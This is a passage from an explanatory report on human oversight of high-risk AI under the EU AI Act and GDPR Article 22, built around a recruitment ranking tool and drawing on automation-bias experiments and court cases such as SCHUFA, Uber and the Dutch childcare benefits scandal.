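| The tool's version, the rank and score, and the application as the recruiter saw it | What information the recruiter had |
| The recruiter's name, training date and permissions at that time | Whether a trained person had the authority to overrule |
| When the application became available, when the recruiter opened and closed it, and when the invitations went out | Whether there was time to read it and still change the result |
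| The recruiter's own judgement, recorded before the score appears where possible | Whether the recruiter formed an independent view |
| The reason for the decision | Whether the recruiter considered this application in particular |
| Any later reversal, and who made it | Whether the recruiter's decision took effect |

Janssen presents these conditions as necessary but not sufficient, because a well-structured record can still be incomplete or false. The log is better evidence that a review was missing than that it was done well. For example, an application that was open for four seconds almost certainly had no proper review, but one that was open for six minutes may have stayed on the screen while the recruiter did something else.

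The argument has not yet been tested empirically. Janssen plans to give three panels of experts different kinds of records and compare how many questions they answer correctly, but has not reported results. The argument also covers only yes-or-no facts about particular events. A log can help establish whether a recruiter could have invited a particular applicant, but the detection rate still has to be measured on test cases.

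Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the logs that the system generates automatically for at least six months, as far as those logs are under their control. If recruiters write their reasons in the applicant database, those notes may not count as the tool's logs, and the database might delete them earlier. The requirement may also not cover the company's logs if the system runs on the vendor's servers, because the vendor may hold them. The company should therefore set one retention period for the logs and the notes, and have any vendor agree to hand over the logs on request.

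These records are also personal data about the recruiters. A company can check whether recruiters read applications without recording every mouse movement, and staff who feel watched may start opening documents just to improve their recorded times.

### Reporting problems and suspending the tool

Article 26(5) distinguishes a risk from a serious incident. The Act takes its definition of a risk from EU product law. In essence, a system presents a risk if it could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights more than is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose or under foreseeable conditions of use. If a deployer has reason to think using the system according to the instructions may create such a risk, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority.

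A serious incident is one that has already led to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A tool that systematically ranked women lower, in breach of equal-treatment law, would probably qualify, but one good driver's low rank normally would not. When a serious incident occurs, the deployer must immediately inform first the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The provider must also report it under Article 73, normally no later than 15 days after learning of it.

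At the logistics company, "informing the provider" means recruiters telling the developers. This is easy, but it could lead everyone to think they have reported the problem. The company must still notify the authority, and compliance staff should be able to send that notice without the head of recruitment's approval. Article 26(12) then requires the company to cooperate with any action the authority takes.

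Suppose the monthly check in March shows that the tool underrates applicants with foreign licences. The company may have an internal rule to suspend the tool after two bad months in a row. Such a rule helps with small fluctuations, but it cannot postpone the legal duty. If the March figures cover enough cases to give reason to suspect a risk, the company has to act in March, even if the developers promise a fix within days.

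Article 26(5) requires the deployer to suspend "the use of that system", so the safer course is to stop the whole tool, including the ranking for warehouse staff, until someone has shown that the fault affects only van drivers. In October, that would leave ten recruiters with 4,000 applications a week and no ranking. The head of recruitment would then have a strong reason to wait for another month of data before stopping it, so compliance staff need the power to stop the tool on their own.

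## Whether documented oversight works in practice

The logistics company's oversight measures help applicants only if its recruiters notice the tool's mistakes and correct them. That may not happen even if the company describes the measures correctly and the recruiters follow every step. Researchers have tested how well people catch and correct such mistakes, mostly with simulated tools in recruitment, banking and medicine. Courts have also examined real cases in which an organisation said that a person had made the decision.

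### Biased advice in hiring and lending

The experiment closest to the ranking tool is reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. The researchers asked 528 people in Italy and Germany, who became the "applicants" for jobs and loans, to add up numbers for five minutes and to decide how much of a loan to pay back. They then trained AI models to predict from personal details who had done well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The "fair" models used neither.

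In summer 2023, 1,411 HR and banking professionals from the two countries each chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third worked without AI, a third with a fair model and a third with a generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with a generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

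Despite the warning, participants followed the generic models as readily as the fair ones, though they followed neither very closely. Even when the AI's overall grade for one applicant was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. The advice still changed the overall result. Participants without AI favoured women and Germans. Those with a fair model favoured Germans but not women, and those with a generic model discriminated against women and Italians.

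The professionals in this experiment disagreed with the AI's advice in about half of all cases and still passed on the model's bias, because a small push in the same direction adds up over many decisions. A manager who saw only how often recruiters rejected the advice would probably conclude that they were thinking for themselves.

Gaudeul and colleagues interpret their results as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software, rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI. Their own preferences for certain applicants also influenced their choices about as much with AI as without it.

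The experiment is limited because adding up numbers is a poor substitute for driving a van, and because participants saw only six facts about each applicant, including gender, nationality and income. Real recruiters usually see more. At the logistics company, they may see names and photos in the application, even though the tool does not use them. The company could hide these details until a recruiter has recorded a judgement, which would reduce a bias that the developers cannot remove by improving the tool.

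Thirteen of the professionals also took part in interviews and workshops. They saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted more guidance on when to override the AI and were concerned that they never learned whether a decision had turned out well. The head of recruitment can give recruiters that guidance, along with feedback such as how the people they hired are doing after six months.

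A US experiment found a much stronger effect. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 people job descriptions with five résumés each, and four minutes per job to choose three candidates for interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all about equally qualified, so choosing three people usually meant preferring one group. The fifth candidate lacked qualifications and was included to disguise the study's purpose. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the simulated AI's recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Experience with hiring or with AI made no difference in an exploratory analysis.

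Kyra Wilson, the study's lead author, said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases."

Participants in this study had little reason to disagree with the AI, because the candidates it recommended were as good as the others. That may explain why they followed it much more closely than the professionals in Italy and Germany did. For the same reason, no single choice was a mistake, and the bias showed only across many vacancies. A recruiter at the logistics company could not detect such a bias while filling one vacancy, however carefully they read. Compliance staff could detect it through their monthly comparison, if it covers enough cases.

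Combining people with AI might also reduce bias. Kaya and Bogers (2026), one of whom works at the Danish job site Jobindex, see potential for this in recruiting, but note that few studies have compared the fairness of decisions made by people, by AI and by both together.

### Training, effort and explanations

Much of the recent evidence on automation bias comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a diagnosis with a known answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in summer 2025 in which 44 physicians worked on six invented patient cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They were free to consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

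The researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions shown to half of the physicians. These physicians averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those shown unaltered suggestions. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If it came only from the three cases with errors, the loss in those cases was about twice as large.

The course evidently did not fully protect the physicians from the tool's errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unknown whether the course helped at all. A usable tool would also make errors in fewer than half of all cases, and people may look for errors less when they are rare.

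A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 physicians with AI training. One group saw only ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which again contained errors. The other group also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case that combined the assessments of three other language models. The second group scored 7.6 points higher, although the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial cannot show which of the two cues helped.

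The traffic light showed physicians where to look, which a general reminder about automation bias cannot do. The developers of the ranking tool could do something similar by marking applications that include certificates rarely found in the test data. They would have to check that recruiters do not then pay less attention to unmarked applications.

Experience partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists read 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

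The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The finding about extra work supports making it as easy for recruiters to disagree with the ranking as to agree with it.

Explanations can improve people's decisions or make them worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model that cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model. The table shows how they responded when their own answer differed from the model's.

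| Situation | No supporting source | Supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right: physicians adopt its answer | 34% | 77% |
| The model is wrong: physicians keep their own answer | 92% | 35% |

The physicians benefited overall because the model was right more often than they were. But a source that seemed to support a wrong answer made them much more likely to accept that answer. The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, so some may have rated the source more generously because they already believed the model.

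The ranking tool displays three of the applicant's answers beside each score to explain it. These reasons will probably make recruiters find the score more convincing, whether or not it is right. The company should therefore test the tool with and without the reasons, and keep them only if they help recruiters catch more planted errors. Asking recruiters which version they prefer would not show whether the reasons help them catch errors.

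### Whether adding a person improves the result

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reported them as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual results, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever performed better (g = −0.23).

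The results depended on who was better at the task. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination was better than either (g = 0.46). Where the AI alone outperformed people, the combination was worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
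| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the software. This is a practical reason for the Act to require competent overseers. A recruiter who cannot judge applications without the tool is unlikely to know when its ranking is wrong.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for studies, read them and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the people or the AI working alone (g = −0.35).

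Explanations had no significant effect in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 data people improved more when the AI explained its output. People also improved more when they and the AI did different parts of the task. These comparisons are exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ in other ways from those without. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, although they had a second AI agent check more.

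Dividing the task between recruiters and the ranking tool would suit this case. Recruiters could judge ten random applications without seeing the scores, which would provide an independent check that the tool cannot provide for itself. Looking at a score and deciding whether to agree mostly repeats the tool's work.

Both meta-analyses measure performance on a task, while Article 14 is about preventing harm, so neither settles whether oversight is worth having. A recruiter could lower the tool's average accuracy through needless overrides yet still stop it from excluding everyone with a foreign licence, or could raise the average and miss that problem. The company therefore has to measure serious errors and differences between groups separately from overall accuracy.

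### What Article 22 of the GDPR requires

Courts have mostly dealt with human review under data protection law. As the EU Court of Justice sets out in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A recital gives online recruitment "without any human intervention" as an example.

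Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. People can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

These rules stop applying when a human plays a real part in the decision, so organisations have a reason to claim that one did. The courts have had to decide what counts as a real part.

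#### SCHUFA

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely consumers are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her her data and delete some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose how it weighted the factors, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it only supplied information to lenders, who made the decisions.

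The Court rejected this argument, according to the National Law Review. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it (as quoted by the law firm Michalsons) to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* notes that the Court relied on the point that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The case then went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

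The Wiesbaden court had pointed out that a lender could not explain the logic behind the score to the applicant, because the lender did not have that information. Without it, a loan officer would also have struggled to spot a mistake. The Court of Justice's ruling does not mean that every score counts as a decision, though. If lenders had often granted loans despite a low score, the Court would have had less reason to treat the score as decisive.

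At the logistics company, recruiters open 40 of 200 applications, so the ranking nearly decides the outcome for the other 160 applicants. The Court has not ruled on such a case, and the company could argue that recruiters choose whom to invite and the tool rejects nobody. If a court disagreed, the company would need one of the three exceptions, most likely that the ranking is necessary for entering into a contract. The second look it offers applicants on request would then become a legal duty.

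#### Uber and Ola

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a case summary by a labour-market foundation, Uber argued in its defence that its system raised a signal and one or more members of a risk team in Kraków then investigated each case manually.

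The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its team's involvement in deactivating drivers was "much more than a purely symbolic act", and treated the decisions as solely automated. The barrister Turner (2023) explains that this overturned the lower court's view. Uber had not heard the drivers before deactivating them, and the court saw no examples or figures of cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block before deciding. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) adds that Uber could not use trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions.

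A description of its review procedure was of little use to Uber without records of particular reviews. These could have shown who reviewed the case, what evidence they saw, whether they contacted the driver and how often the team disagreed with the system. In October 2023, an Amsterdam court found that Uber had failed to comply with the appeal ruling in the case of two drivers. It ordered the company to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day (Faragher, 2023, *Uber fined after 'robo-firing' drivers*).

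According to WageIndicator's summary of that case, the Ola drivers asked about a fraud probability score, an earning profile and the allocation of journeys. In 2021 the lower court had found that Ola's system made certain deductions from drivers' pay without any human involvement. The appeal court largely granted the drivers' requests for information across the three cases, as the legal scholar Metikoš (2023) notes.

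In a collective claim from 2026, WIE International alleges that Uber breaches Article 22 of the GDPR when its software sets drivers' pay and decides which drivers are offered a ride. No team could review these decisions one by one.

#### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefits by their risk of being incorrect. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, so the process formally included a human. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reported that these officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. One of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In December 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of data on nationality.

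The officials did not have the reasons for the score, so they could not tell whether nationality had contributed to it. Better records would have helped them find out. But the worst harm came from how the authority treated parents afterwards. It often demanded back a whole year's benefits, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. The authority held that the law required this, and the highest administrative court agreed until October 2019. An official who saw that a family had made an honest mistake had little power to reduce the sum.

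The model was also only one way families came under suspicion. For example, investigators targeted whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 on what it called unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

### Which failures a better document could prevent

One way to separate these failures is to ask whether a complete and accurate file would have changed how the affected person was treated.

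| What went wrong | Where it happened | What a better file could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could show that a review took place | Uber | Proved the review, if there was one |
| Reviewers did not know the reasons for a score | SCHUFA's customers, Dutch officials | Revealed the gap before launch, so that someone could fill it or stop the project |
| Reviewers accepted convincing but wrong advice | The physicians' trials | Very little, since many knew the risk from their training |
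| Reviewers added their own bias | The Joint Research Centre's experiment | Very little; only a comparison of outcomes reveals it |
| The rules were too harsh | Dutch childcare benefits | Nothing, unless it led someone to change the rules |

Uber's risk team may have investigated carefully and kept poor records, or it may have confirmed whatever the system flagged. An outsider cannot tell which, and the court left the burden of proof with Uber. An employer with diligent recruiters but no logs would be in the same position.

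Documentation can also weaken oversight if people stop checking because the file looks complete. The Act requires the logistics company to document its oversight measures, and a well-written entry might satisfy compliance staff who have never watched a recruiter use the tool. They should spend an afternoon with a recruiter before approving the entry.

### The case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a US researcher on technology policy, made the best-known case against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in government. He concludes from empirical evidence that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. He also argues that if officials and the public believe a person will catch the errors, an agency can adopt a system that would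 otherwise be unacceptable.

Third, Green argues that when something goes wrong, the agency can blame the employee who approved the result, although others bought the system, set the workload and decided what the employee would see. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had earlier called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. At the logistics company, that person could be a recruiter who overlooks a wrong score at the end of an October day.

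Ben Wilson, Matimba Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, extend this criticism to companies. Humanwashing, like greenwashing, presents a product in the best light. It does so by mentioning a "human in the loop" without explaining what the person does. They also point out that the proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, giving companies a legal incentive to claim one. Readers who see the phrase should ask what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it.

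*Humanwashing* is a conceptual paper and does not measure how often companies do this. Its plans for future research include surveys of what reviewers do in practice, such as how often they override the AI.

Green's criticism applies only partly to the AI Act. Green was writing about rules that often rely on oversight as the main protection, whereas the Act combines it with requirements on data, testing and accuracy. Human oversight also does not take a system out of the high-risk class, so a company has no reason to add a nominal reviewer for that purpose. A nominal reviewer might still help the company under Article 22 of the GDPR, which makes the Uber ruling important.

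Green's criticism about evidence applies directly to the Act. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively, but it does not require the provider to test this with real overseers. The provider of a recruitment tool carries out its own conformity assessment, so it can launch the tool without anyone else having checked whether recruiters catch its errors.

### Conditions and institutional checks

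Defenders of human oversight mostly accept that it often fails, and ask what makes it succeed. Baum and Laux write that overseers need the capacities, information and authority to be effective. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list four conditions: enough power to change what the system does, access to the relevant facts, self-control (which includes being alert and not exhausted), and intentions that fit the role. Intentions matter because a recruiter who only wants to get through the list of applicants will not use the other three.

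The conditions help explain the cases above. The Dutch officials lacked both information about the score and the power to soften its consequences. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had the power to choose and knew about the bias, but some put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. More training on how the model works would have done little to change that.

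The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece from before the Act was final, mentions child welfare experts who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm. But it also reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The piece called for mandatory oversight tests, which legislators did not adopt.

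Green proposes an institutional alternative in which an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public could then review this justification before the agency adopts the system. The proposal suits public bodies better than private employers, but a company could ask its works council whether using the system is justified and whether people can oversee it.

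EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of its experiment, likewise recommends moving from individual overseers to a system of checks. It proposes clear guidelines on when to override the AI, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and data for decision-makers on their own performance and possible biases. Such data should help recruiters correct themselves, as long as managers keep it out of appraisals.

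The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, took a similar position in a September 2025 paper on human oversight of automated decisions. The Supervisor considers many common assumptions about how people monitor such systems too optimistic or too simple, but proposes practical measures for providers and deployers rather than rejecting oversight altogether. The paper is not binding on the logistics company.

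These replies are convincing as long as someone checks whether the conditions hold. A company can run a small check modelled on the hiring experiments. The developers make a test copy of the ranking tool that deliberately lowers the scores of applicants with foreign licences. Five recruiters see the normal scores and five see the altered ones. All ten judge the same 40 applications, 20 of them from people with foreign licences, which takes each recruiter about four hours.

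Each group then makes 100 decisions about applicants with foreign licences. If the first group invites 50% of them and the second only 30%, the margin of error on this 20-point difference is roughly 13 points, and somewhat more in practice because decisions by the same recruiter tend to be similar. The test could therefore detect a large effect but not a small one, so the monthly comparison of outcomes remains necessary.

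If the altered scores change the invitations that much, the recruiters are passing on the tool's bias. The technical documentation should then no longer list their review of the applications as a safeguard against this risk. The developers would have to remove the bias from the tool, or recruiters would have to judge these applications before seeing a score.
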